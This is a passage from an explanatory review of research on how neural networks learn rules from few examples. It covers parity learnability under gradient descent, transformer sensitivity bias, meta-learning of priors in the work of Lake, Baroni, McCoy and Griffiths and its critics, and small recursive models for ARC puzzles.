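Parity offers no such clues. A guess with nine correct positions and one wrong one agrees with the true rule only when the wrong position and the missing position hold the same bit, which happens on half of all inputs. A guess with no correct positions also agrees on half. The learner therefore gets no sign of progress until it has all ten positions.

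The same problem appears in the gradient. Write the labels y as +1 and −1, let f(x) be the network's output, and take the loss to be ½(f(x) − y)². The gradient for a weight w is the average over the examples of

(f(x) − y) × ∂f(x)/∂w

Only the part of the gradient that contains y depends on the hidden subset. If ∂f(x)/∂w stays between −1 and 1, this part is the correlation between the label and a bounded function of the input. Different parity rules are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of that function's correlations with all N possible rules add up to at most 1. The average square is at most 1/N, so a typical correlation is at most 1/√N. If the rule uses 10 of 100 positions, √N is about 4.2 million, and the useful part of the gradient is typically below 0.00000024.

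Chance variation hides a signal this small. An average over m random examples varies by roughly 1/√m, which is 0.001 for a million examples, about 4,000 times the signal. The network can still lower its training loss by fitting this variation, but it then memorises the examples.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, extend this reasoning to other kinds of rule. They define the cross-predictability of a class of rules as the average squared correlation between two rules drawn at random from it. For these parity rules it is about 1/N. They prove that when cross-predictability is extremely small, gradient descent with large batches and slightly noisy gradients does little better than guessing, unless the network or the number of steps is enormous. This holds for any architecture and starting weights.

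### A lower bound on the number of examples

Singhal and colleagues derive a minimum number of examples for a restricted form of training that changes one weight at a time. At each step it takes a fresh batch, rounds each example's gradient for that weight to b bits, and changes the weight according to the average. Suppose that, for every possible subset, this procedure has at least a 5/6 chance of reaching an error of 25% or less. Then the number of fresh examples it uses must be at least on the order of

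√N / 2^b

The proof translates training on q examples into roughly q × 2^b questions about averages, with answers about as accurate as averages over q × 2^b examples. Telling a parity rule from random labels requires the number of questions multiplied by the number of examples behind that accuracy to be at least about N. So (q × 2^b)² must be at least about N, which gives the bound.

The table shows the result for 10 positions out of 100. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

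| Bits per gradient (b) | Minimum number of examples, √N/2^b |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 260,000 |
| 8 | 16,000 |
| 16 | 63 |
| 32 | 0.001 |

At 32 bits, a common training precision, the minimum is far below one example, so the bound imposes no constraint. At 16 bits, which Singhal and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the minimum is close to the 44 examples that every learner needs anyway.

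Another result in the same paper suggests that the 8-bit figure might be a fair guide even for more precise training. If gradients change smoothly as the weights change, a run with rounded gradients stays close to a run without rounding, so the extra bits would make little practical difference. However, the possible distance between the two runs grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, so this argument is weak for long training.

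Ordinary training also differs from the setting of the bound because it updates all the weights at every step and goes through the same examples many times. The bound is therefore suggestive for the networks people actually train, but it doesn't prove anything about them.

### Gradient descent can imitate other learners

Abbe and Sandon also prove that a network of moderate size, trained by gradient descent on one example at a time, can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. This rules out any general claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity. The network needs specially constructed starting weights, but these do not depend on the rule to be learned. In effect, the starting weights contain a computer, and the gradient from each example writes that example into its memory. For parity, such a network could carry out Gaussian elimination.

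With larger batches, the result depends on numerical precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the imitation still works if the rounding error in the gradient is below 1/(8B), where B is the batch size. A sufficiently precise average still contains enough detail to recover a single example. For a batch of 20, the limit is 1/160, which requires about 8 bits of precision. Gradient descent that uses the same 100,000 examples at every step requires about 20 bits. With much coarser gradients or much larger batches, training is no more powerful than a statistical-query learner.

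Nobody trains networks this way in practice, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace an ordinary algorithm with an imitation of it. Their result shows that the obstacle to learning parity must be something more specific than gradient descent, such as random starting weights. They conjecture that training from random weights fails, even with exact gradients, whenever the target rule is almost uncorrelated with the functions that random networks compute.

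Ordinary networks do learn parity rules when the hidden subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of networks on parities of k hidden bits out of n. On small problems, the networks suddenly learned the rule after roughly n^O(k) steps, meaning n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to the limit for statistical-query learners. Their analysis also shows that gradient descent steadily strengthens the correct solution long before accuracy begins to rise, rather than finding it by chance. The statistical-query limit describes these networks quite well, even though no theorem guarantees that it applies to ordinary training. Networks can learn a parity of two or three bits, but the number of steps soon becomes impractical as k grows.

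### Networks trained with 200 and 100,000 examples

Singhal and colleagues also tested the hidden-subset rule when they compared training methods with 200 examples per task. Networks trained from scratch scored 50.3% to 51.3% on new 100-bit strings. Fine-tuned networks scored 50.4% to 50.7%, even though the researchers chose the fine-tuning settings that did best on the test data. They also tried eight learning rates and five batch sizes for one of the networks trained from scratch, and the best result was 51.1%.

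Pretraining helped on some other tasks, such as deciding from a list of a graph's edges whether the graph has many separate parts. The best fine-tuned network scored 65.7% on that task, compared with 54.7% for the best network trained from scratch.

To test whether more data would help, Singhal and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 75 million weights, on 100,000 examples per task for 1,000 passes. It fitted the training labels almost perfectly in every run. The table gives its accuracy on new inputs.

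| Task | Length 20 | Length 25 | Length 30 | Length 50 | Length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 53.9% | 49.8% | 50.5% | 49.2% | 50.7% |
| Parity after a local update | 99.9% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 50.4% |
| Is the number prime? | 59.8% | 58.7% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

The rule in the second task first replaces each bit with a combination of that bit and its two neighbours, then checks whether the number of 1s is odd. The network learned this rule on 20-bit strings but not on 25-bit strings. One possible reason is that 100,000 examples cover about a tenth of all 20-bit strings but only 0.3% of all 25-bit strings.

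For comparison, the guarantee for short programs from the previous section gives at least 99.5% accuracy on the hidden-subset rule with the same 100,000 examples, if someone can find a short program that fits them.

These failures are worse than the lower bound requires. There are only 184,756 ways to choose ten positions in a 20-bit string, so √N is about 430, yet the network scored only 53.9% with 100,000 examples. Full parity, where every position counts, is an even clearer case because there is only one such rule for each length, so N is 1 and the bound is trivial. The networks trained from scratch on 200 examples still failed to learn it. Abbe and Sandon's conjecture might apply to full parity, since a random network's output is unlikely to correlate with it. But then the cause would be the functions that a network computes at the start of training, which depend on its architecture.

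The result for 100,000 examples comes from only one small network with one learning rate. The number of training steps may also matter as much as the number of examples. Training ran for about 390,000 steps, and Barak and colleagues' results suggest that learning a subset of ten bits could take far more.

### Why transformers avoid sensitive functions

All the networks in those experiments were transformers, which have a specific difficulty with parity related to its sensitivity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) defines the sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given input as the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. Sensitivity is 100 at every input for full parity on 100 bits, and 1 for the rule "return the first bit". For the rule "are most of the bits 1?" on 101 bits, it averages about 8, because one flip changes the output only when the numbers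 of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why transformers struggle to learn parity. A transformer combines information from different positions through attention, which takes weighted averages. When attention spreads over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n, but it must reverse the answer for parity. A transformer can achieve this with layer normalisation, which divides a set of numbers by their standard deviation and so greatly magnifies small differences when the numbers are nearly equal. Chiang and Cholak had earlier used this effect to construct a transformer that computes parity, but they also found that gradient descent did not discover such a solution in practice.

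The magnification also makes the solution fragile, because it amplifies small changes in the weights as well as in the input. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes a highly sensitive function, even a tiny random change to its weights will considerably alter its predictions on long inputs. Such solutions are isolated in the space of possible weights, which makes them hard for gradient descent to reach. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on longer and longer inputs, the loss around the solution became steeper for parity but changed little for the majority rule.

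A follow-up, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026), proves a stronger result. Once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs at which no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has no such inputs, whether it covers all the bits or a hidden subset, and neither does "return the first bit". The weights that compute these functions therefore take up zero volume in parameter space, and Kövér and colleagues call the functions provably unlearnable. In their experiments, trained transformers kept the bias toward low sensitivity but reliably learned the majority rule.

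"Provably unlearnable" seems too strong. Hahn and Rofin cite evidence that transformers learn the first-bit rule and other rules with few relevant bits quite well. The new theorem concerns a single set of weights that must work at every length, and the lengths it covers can be very large. For a transformer with 6 layers and a width of 256, the formula requires about 3 × 10³² of these insensitive inputs at 100 bits, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist, so the theorem can apply to such a network only at greater lengths. Kövér and colleagues also acknowledge that a precise link between sensitivity and what training can find is still missing.

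A preference for low sensitivity can help in other settings. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness. But the preference can also make a network miss the true rule when its inputs contain errors. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) considers random rules on a few bits, with training inputs in which some bits are wrong. The best predictor for these inputs is, on average, less sensitive than the true rule, so a transformer tends to learn that predictor instead.

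These results concern functions with a single yes-or-no output, so they don't directly show how a transformer will handle rules that produce whole lists or grids.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

If averaging alone caused the trouble with parity, every network trained by gradient descent should have the same trouble. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* by comparing transformers and recurrent networks on the same tasks. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. The study used the LSTM, which dates from 1997, and the Dense-SSM, in which each input symbol selects a matrix that multiplies the memory.

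The main task was to add up a sequence of numbers modulo m, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by m. With m = 2 this is full parity. A learner can solve it by tracking a running total, which has m possible states. Ebrahimi and colleagues varied m from 2 to 100 and the maximum length from 5 to 30. For each combination they searched for the smallest training set that was enough to learn the task. They tried each size with three learning rates and five random starts, and counted it as enough if any of the 15 runs succeeded. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

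The table gives the smallest training sets for parity when the networks saw only the final answer and the training sequences varied in length.

| Maximum length | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 549 | 21 | 27 |
| 20 | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
| 30 | Not learned | 54 | 70 |

The transformer's successes are less impressive than they look because it needed a large share of the possible sequences. It needed more than half of the 60 binary sequences of length 2 to 5. Of the 2,044 sequences of length 2 to 10, it needed over a quarter, while the LSTM needed about 1%.

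The models also needed more examples as the number of states grew. For sequences of up to five numbers, the transformer needed 2,600 examples with five states and failed with ten. The LSTM needed 387 examples with five states and 11,800 with fifteen, and failed with twenty. The Dense-SSM succeeded with fifty states, using 15,600 examples.

Transformers did much better when the training data included the intermediate totals, written out one after another following the input. Each step then requires only the previous total and one more number. With five states and sequences of up to 20 numbers, 1,700 examples were enough. This fits Hahn and Rofin's analysis, in which the fragility disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps. But when the transformer had to give each total at the same position as the corresponding input, it needed 2 million examples, while an LSTM needed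 80.

Recurrent networks lost their advantage when they had to write out the totals after reading the whole input, which required them to remember all of it in a fixed-size memory. In this setup, the LSTM needed 692 examples to learn parity on sequences of up to ten bits, and the transformer needed 198.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' advantage to an "induction bias", named after proof by induction. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so what it learns about updating the total at one position also works at all the others. A transformer can look back over the whole input and may learn a separate method for each length.

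To measure this, they trained separate networks for each length, added up the examples these needed, and divided the sum by the number that one network needed for all the lengths together. A result above 1 means that learning one length helps with the others. For recurrent networks the result was well above 1, except when they wrote out the totals after the input. For transformers that wrote out the totals in this way, it was 0.28, so one network for all lengths needed over three times as many examples as the separate networks combined.

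This is strong evidence against blaming gradient descent alone, since all these networks learned from gradients, and the recurrent ones learned full parity from a few dozen examples. But the study did not test parity over a hidden subset, the rule that the statistical-query argument is about, so it does not show whether recurrent networks would do any better on it. The study also covers only small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks.

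### Learning to count from one example

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained networks on a single example. In one experiment, the example paired an input of 40 a's with an output of 40 b's. Two obvious rules fit this example: "write as many b's as there are a's" and "always write 40 b's". The researchers trained each type of network 100 times from different random weights, then tested it on inputs of 30 to 50 a's.

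All 100 LSTMs without attention and 99 of the 100 with attention counted correctly at every test length. More than 90% of the transformers and convolutional networks (which process a sequence through small sliding windows) wrote 40 b's regardless of the input. So different architectures learned different rules from the same example and training procedure.

The LSTMs' preference also depended on the length of the example. When the training example had only 10 letters, none of them learned to count. In another test, the output was twice as long as the input. Trained on 10 a's and 20 b's, 95% of the LSTMs without attention learned to add 10, but trained on 20 a's and 40 b's, 94% learned to multiply by two. A person would probably see both as examples of doubling. The test inputs in the doubling task were within three letters of the training length, so the results do not show that the networks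 could double much longer inputs.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured these preferences as description lengths. They trained a network on the original example, added further examples that followed one candidate rule, and recorded how poorly the network predicted each new output before learning from it. The total is the rule's description length for that network, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). For LSTMs without attention and an example of 40 letters, the description length was 0.01 nats for counting and 97.5 for the constant answer. For transformers, it was more than 113 nats for counting and less than 12 for the constant answer. The choice of architecture therefore acts much like the choice of language in program search, because both affect which rules have short descriptions.

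This suggests that networks have inductive biases, but often ones that suit other rules. The transformers that failed to count did well on a test of nested structure. They saw four training examples, each with one symbol in the middle and four identical symbols on either side. The output was the middle symbol, which was also the fifth, so the examples fitted both "choose the middle symbol" and "choose the fifth symbol". On inputs of other lengths, 69% of the transformers consistently chose the middle symbol, and all of them did when the embedding (the list of numbers that represents each symbol) was larger. The convolutional networks always chose the fifth. Linguists have argued that children need a similar preference for nested structure to learn some rules of grammar.

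## The case that networks can be taught the right prior

A network's inductive bias depends on its starting weights as well as its architecture. Several cognitive scientists therefore argue that an ordinary network can learn a rule from a few examples if earlier training has given its starting weights a suitable prior. Such a network needs no program search, grammar or other symbolic machinery to learn a new task.

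McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, point out that strong inductive biases have usually come with rigid representations, as in Bayesian models that search over symbolic rules, and weak biases with flexible representations, as in neural networks. But in principle the strength of a bias does not depend on the form of the representation, so a network might acquire the biases of a symbolic model and keep its own flexibility.

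### The SCAN test

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni drew attention to the problem in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), which introduced SCAN, a set of artificial commands. A network reads a command such as "walk twice" and must write the actions WALK WALK. In one test, "jump" appears in the training data only on its own, paired with JUMP, while other verbs appear in many combinations. The network must then write the actions for commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

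According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks that Lake and Baroni tried were almost perfect when the data was split randomly into training and test commands. They did very poorly when they had to combine a word they had seen only in isolation with other words, or produce longer action sequences. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni ran the "jump" test on an ordinary transformer. It made no errors on commands like those in its training data, but got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong.

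A person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in any number of sentences. In *Generalization without systematicity*, Lake and Baroni suggested that networks need such large training sets partly because they lack this ability.

### Practising on many small tasks

Meta-learning trains a network on a long series of small learning problems, or episodes, so that it becomes better at new ones. The procedure repeats five steps:

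1. Sample a rule system, such as a small invented language, from a distribution that the researcher has chosen.
2. Generate a few study examples from it, and some queries with known answers.
3. Let the network use the study examples to answer the queries.
4. Compute the loss on those answers.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower the loss.

The rules change with every episode, so memorising one episode's answers does not help with the next. The network has to get better at working out rules from study examples.

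Step 3 has two common versions. In memory-based meta-learning, the network receives the study examples together with the query and answers without changing its weights. After training, it handles a new task by in-context learning. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a temporary copy of the network first trains on the study examples by gradient descent and then answers the queries. Step 5 changes the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that rule system better. A MAML-trained network still updates its weights on the examples of each new task, as in test-time training.

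### Why the practice leads to Bayesian predictions

Let h be a rule system, D the study examples, x a query and y its answer. Let q(y | x, D) be the probability that the network gives to answer y. Now take all the episodes that happen to share the same D and x. Different rule systems can produce the same examples, so the correct answer may vary among these episodes. If the choice of query reveals nothing about the rule, answer y is correct with frequency

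P(y | x, D) = Σ P(h | D) × P(y | x, h)

where the sum runs over all rule systems h. This is the Bayesian prediction. It weights each rule system's answer by the probability of that system given the examples. The network's average loss over the same episodes is

−Σ P(y | x, D) × log q(y | x, D)

where the sum runs over all answers y. This loss is smallest when q equals P, so training pushes the network's probabilities towards the Bayesian ones.

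Suppose 90% of the episodes that show [1, 3, 9, 7] becoming [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7] come from the rule "repeat every element twice". The other 10% come from "repeat the first four elements twice, keep the rest as they are". The query is a list of six numbers, so the two rules give different answers. A network that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. Its loss falls to 0.33 if it gives the first rule's answer a probability of 0.9, but rises to 0.47 if it gives that answer an overconfident 0.99.

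The prior P(h) is how often rule system h appears in training. To teach a network to prefer short programs, a researcher could sample programs of length L with probability 2^(−L). The network does not have to list the rules or calculate their probabilities.

Large language models may acquire a prior in a similar way, although nobody designs their episodes. A document has a subject, a format and often a pattern that runs from the earlier words to the later ones, so training a model to predict the next token rewards it for inferring that pattern from the text so far. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat in-context learning as a form of meta-learning in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, with the weights representing a probability distribution over tasks and the prompt narrowing it. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* notes a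 similar formal connection to Bayesian inference for networks that learn from rewards.

The derivation applies only to a network with the lowest possible average loss, which real training may not reach. It also places no constraint on how the network responds to study examples that never occur in training, because those examples add nothing to the loss.

### People and a network learn an invented language

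Lake and Baroni call their version of memory-based meta-learning "meta-learning for compositionality". They tested it on an invented language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. The words in the examples below varied between participants.

| Instruction | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| dax | RED | Each of four basic words names one colour |
| dax fep | RED RED RED | "fep" repeats the word before it three times |
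| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN | "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED | "kiki" swaps what comes before it and after it |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN | "blicket" applies first, then "kiki" |

The researchers gave 25 online participants 14 study instructions with their outputs, then asked for the outputs of 10 new instructions. The study instructions stayed on the screen, so the test did not depend on memory.

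The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is small by current standards. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar of four basic words and three function words. Lake and Baroni excluded the grammar used in the human test from training. The table compares people with the most systematic of the trained networks, using answers sampled according to the network's probabilities.

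| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers that were longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that turned each word into exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

When the same network always gave its most probable answer, it got every instruction right.

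The network's human-like errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lake and Baroni trained it to make them. During training, they sometimes replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake, at roughly the rate at which people made it. A symbolic model given the correct grammar and the same human biases predicted people's answers as well as the network did. The network beat that model only on a second task, in which people guessed the meanings of unknown instructions without any examples, and for that task the network had trained on other participants' guesses.

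The accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the network inferred the words' meanings from 14 examples without any change to its weights. The approach also worked on SCAN and on COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The table gives the error rates.

| Test | Ordinary transformer | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, commands like those in training | 0.00% | 0.02% |
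| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new words and new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

For these tests, Lake and Baroni made episodes by shuffling the meanings of words, so the network practiced using words with unfamiliar meanings. This did not prepare it for unfamiliar structures, and it got every item wrong on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences and on three kinds of COGS sentence with new or more complex structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but that it will not by itself enable a standard network to generalize beyond them.

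### Distilling a prior over formal languages

In Lake and Baroni's work, the prior was implicit in a generator of grammars. McCoy and Griffiths started from an explicit Bayesian prior and tried to transfer it to a network, a procedure they call inductive bias distillation. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One example is the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, and another is AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on.

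McCoy and Griffiths's prior builds languages from a few primitives, such as joining two strings, choosing between them or repeating a string any number of times, and languages that need fewer primitives are more probable. They sampled 25,000 languages from this prior and used MAML to find starting weights from which an LSTM could learn each language quickly. When they instead trained the network on all 25,000 languages as one large dataset, the results were substantially worse. Distillation also worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs.

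They then tested the network on 56 other languages, which Yang and Piantadosi had earlier used to test a symbolic Bayesian learner. The network received between 1 and 10,000 strings from each language. Its F-score measured how closely the strings to which the network assigned the highest probability matched the most probable strings in the language. An LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many strings as the symbolic learner to reach a given score. The LSTM with distilled weights came close to the symbolic learner, not counting the strings from its 25,000 practice languages. It also learned each language in at most five minutes, while the symbolic learner took between one minute and seven days.

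Unlike the symbolic learner, the network can handle a large body of natural text. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents said to their children, then measured its perplexity on new sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The distilled network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. The difference is statistically reliable but too small to matter much in practice.

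The prior helped more when there was less text. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) reported a perplexity of 51.2 for a small distilled network trained on one thirty-second of the text, and 57.4 for an ordinary network of the same size. When trained on the full text, the distilled network also did better on most tests of repeated structure, such as recognising that "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue" is grammatical.

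*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the same idea to concepts defined by logical formulas. The network acquired a bias toward short formulas and learned concepts much as people do.

### A prior or a counter?

It is less clear that the network acquired the particular prior McCoy and Griffiths intended. They tested this by removing one primitive from the practice languages. Networks that had practised without repetition did much worse on new languages that required it, as expected if the prior had transferred. For English, they had expected the primitive that links separate parts of a string to make a network more responsive to sentences it had just read, but removing that primitive made no difference.

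In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) propose that practice instead gives the network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, which later training can easily find and use. To compare the two explanations, they meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages and varied whether simple or complex languages came up more often. If the networks were learning a prior for simplicity, those that mostly saw complex languages should have done worse, but there was no clear difference.

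Goodale and colleagues also meta-trained networks on a single language, reassigning its symbols in each episode. When the language required counting, as in ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC, this helped at least as much as meta-training on the 5,000 languages. Simpler languages that require no counting gave little or no consistent benefit. Meta-training did not help GRUs, a type of recurrent network that cannot form the same kind of counter.

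This is good evidence against the idea that MAML copies a simplicity prior into the weights. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that starting weights can carry a useful bias, since a ready-made counter is a bias towards rules that involve counting. It also fits the result of removing repetition from the practice languages, because languages that never require a mechanism don't train the network to develop it. In program search, a built-in "duplicate" command similarly makes some rules easy to reach. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that training a language model on formal languages first can help it learn natural language.

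### The argument of "Whither symbols"

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain human thought because they lacked symbols. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". This property is called systematicity. A symbolic system has it because it represents both sentences with the same parts and the same relation, but a network might learn one sentence without the other.

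Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake and McCoy, argue that results like those above have undermined this case. They consider three abilities that researchers once took as signs of symbols in the mind: combining familiar parts in new ways, producing structures never seen before, and learning rules from a few examples. Networks now show all three to a considerable degree. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Meta-trained networks learn formal languages from a few strings, and large language models learn new tasks from examples in a prompt.

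They conclude that a pretrained network's inductive bias makes it a different kind of learner from the same network with random weights. Tests of networks trained from scratch are therefore weak evidence about what networks in general can learn from a few examples. The contrast Singhal and colleagues found on parity, between small networks trained from scratch and GPT-5-Thinking, is consistent with this.

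The argument leaves an important role for symbols. Griffiths and colleagues observe that networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems generated, such as formal languages, computer code and, in their view, natural language. They think symbolic models describe well the problem that a mind or network has to solve, while networks better explain how it does so. They also concede that large language models read trillions of words, whereas a person learns a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million. When networks train on a human amount of text, their linguistic abilities are much less impressive.

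A network may therefore need no symbolic machinery when it learns a new rule, but it must first be trained on a great deal of symbolic data.

### Rules outside the training distribution

Critics reply that the learned prior works only for rules much like those in training. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by retraining Lake and Baroni's transformer, which got 95.2% of new queries right on the standard test. But 178 of the test's 200 grammars reused a combination of rule forms from training, and only one contained a form absent from training, so the test mostly required the network to attach new words to familiar structures.

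Willkomm and colleagues then changed one property at a time. In training, the output of a function word always contained at least two parts, as in "dax fep" for RED RED RED. When the study examples instead showed a function word whose output was a single copy of its argument, so that "dax fep" meant RED, the transformer got 0% of the queries right. These queries had at most three words. An LSTM also did worse on these queries than on familiar rules.

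Accuracy fell as instructions grew longer, even within the training range. From two words to eight, the transformer's accuracy dropped from 98.4% to 64.5%, and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. At nine words, one more than the maximum in training, the transformer scored 16.3%. Training outputs had at most eight symbols, and both networks almost always stopped at eight even when the correct answer was longer.

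Another result conflicts directly with the Bayesian account. More examples should not, on average, make a Bayesian learner's predictions worse. Yet a transformer trained with 15 study examples per episode scored 88% when given 25 examples and only 41% when given 40. The longer input alone may have caused the drop. Even so, the network's predictions could have been Bayesian only for inputs of the size it was trained on.

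*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also describes several examples in which Lake and Baroni's model fails to combine familiar parts. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model struggles with rules only slightly outside its training distribution and behaves unsystematically on many problems within it. They add that even perfect behaviour would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic. This objection matters more for theories of the mind than for how many examples a learner needs.

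Distilled priors have a similar weakness. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) trained one of McCoy and Griffiths's networks on 1,000 strings from the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, the longest with 16 A's. The network achieved a perfect F-score, but that score considers only the 25 most frequent strings. It predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 A's, and ended longer strings too early. Yang and Piantadosi's symbolic learner found the exact rule, which works at any length.

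The network did generalise well beyond its ten examples, which had at most four A's each, and was correct on strings with up to 51 A's. Its errors were also on very rare strings. In this language each extra pair of letters has a probability of two-thirds, so only about one string in 5 million has more than 38 A's. Mistakes on such strings add almost nothing to the average loss, so training that minimises it does little to correct them, whereas a short program that counts gets these strings right automatically.

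Well and colleagues also question whether starting weights can count as a prior. In Bayesian learning, the prior affects the result however long the computation runs, whereas with MAML it affects only where training starts. McCoy and Griffiths stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the data when they had 10 or 100 strings. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network overfitted in all 56 languages, though much more visibly in some than in others. This is unsurprising, because MAML chooses weights that work well after a short training run. But MAML does not determine when to stop, so someone has to decide.

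### Whether broader training solves the problem

We should expect any learner with a prior to fail sometimes outside its training distribution. If a Bayesian learner's prior gives a rule zero probability, the learner can't learn that rule from any number of examples. But a prior such as 2^(−L) gives some probability to every program in its language, so a rule that is unusual but short is still easy to learn. A network's training episodes, by contrast, cover only some of the possible rules, and there is no guarantee that the network can learn the rest.

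The most direct reply is to make the training episodes more varied. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes transformers that learned linear functions from examples in their input. When the training functions were too similar, the networks learned a solution that worked only for functions of that kind. With enough variety, they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions, including kinds absent from training. This shows that a network can learn more than its training distribution requires. But linear functions all have the same form, whereas the rules that Willkomm and colleagues' transformer failed on had a new form.

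In their results, the network could apply new rules that combined familiar components in unfamiliar pairs, but it failed when a component itself was new. Its success with new pairs may explain why Lake and Baroni had reported encouraging results on rules absent from training. A training set that included every component might therefore cover a very large number of rules, just as a small programming language can express many programs, but the designer would still have to know which components to include.

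Another defence from Griffiths and colleagues is that people also make mistakes with long or complicated inputs, partly because of limited memory. This could excuse some of the decline with length, but hardly a score of 0% on instructions of two or three words.

The critics' argument is harder to apply to large language models, because their training data contain far more kinds of rule than any of these experiments, so fewer tasks are entirely new to them. Willkomm and colleagues' results come from small networks trained on a single family of grammars, and do not show that a large model would fail in the same places. But the breadth of the data also makes a large model's success harder to interpret, because researchers usually cannot tell whether the model has inferred an unfamiliar rule or its training data included a similar one.

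## The case for better architectures and training objectives

Besides training a network broadly, researchers can give it a useful bias by choosing a structure, loss and training procedure that make simple, reusable computation the easiest thing to learn. Those who favour this approach argue that a small network can then infer rules from very little data. Ebrahimi and colleagues' results support this argument, since their recurrent networks learned parity from far fewer examples than transformers did.

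Much of the recent evidence comes from ARC puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has about 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Most large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower with more than 10,000 times as many weights. But TRM and similar systems combine several inductive biases, so the overall score does not show which of them helped. Ablations are more informative because researchers remove or replace one component and measure how much the accuracy changes.

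### Applying the same weights repeatedly

Suppose a puzzle's rule is to extend each coloured line until it reaches a wall. A program can do this with a short loop that adds one cell at a time. In an ordinary network each layer has its own weights, so the network may have to learn "add one cell" separately in every layer that uses it. If the layers share their weights, the network learns the step only once. Sharing also allows a long computation with few weights, which leaves the network less room to memorise its examples.

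The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. It has 27 million weights, split between a fast network that works on details and a slow network that updates a more abstract plan. The two networks alternate many times. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, notes that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 after training from scratch on about 1,000 examples, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5%.

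TRM replaces the two networks with a single one that has only two transformer layers. It works with three arrays of numbers: x represents the input grid, y the current answer, and z the intermediate results, a kind of scratchpad. One pass goes as follows:

1. Start with x and with initial values for y and z.
2. Update z several times, using x, y and the current z.
3. Update y once, using z and the current y.
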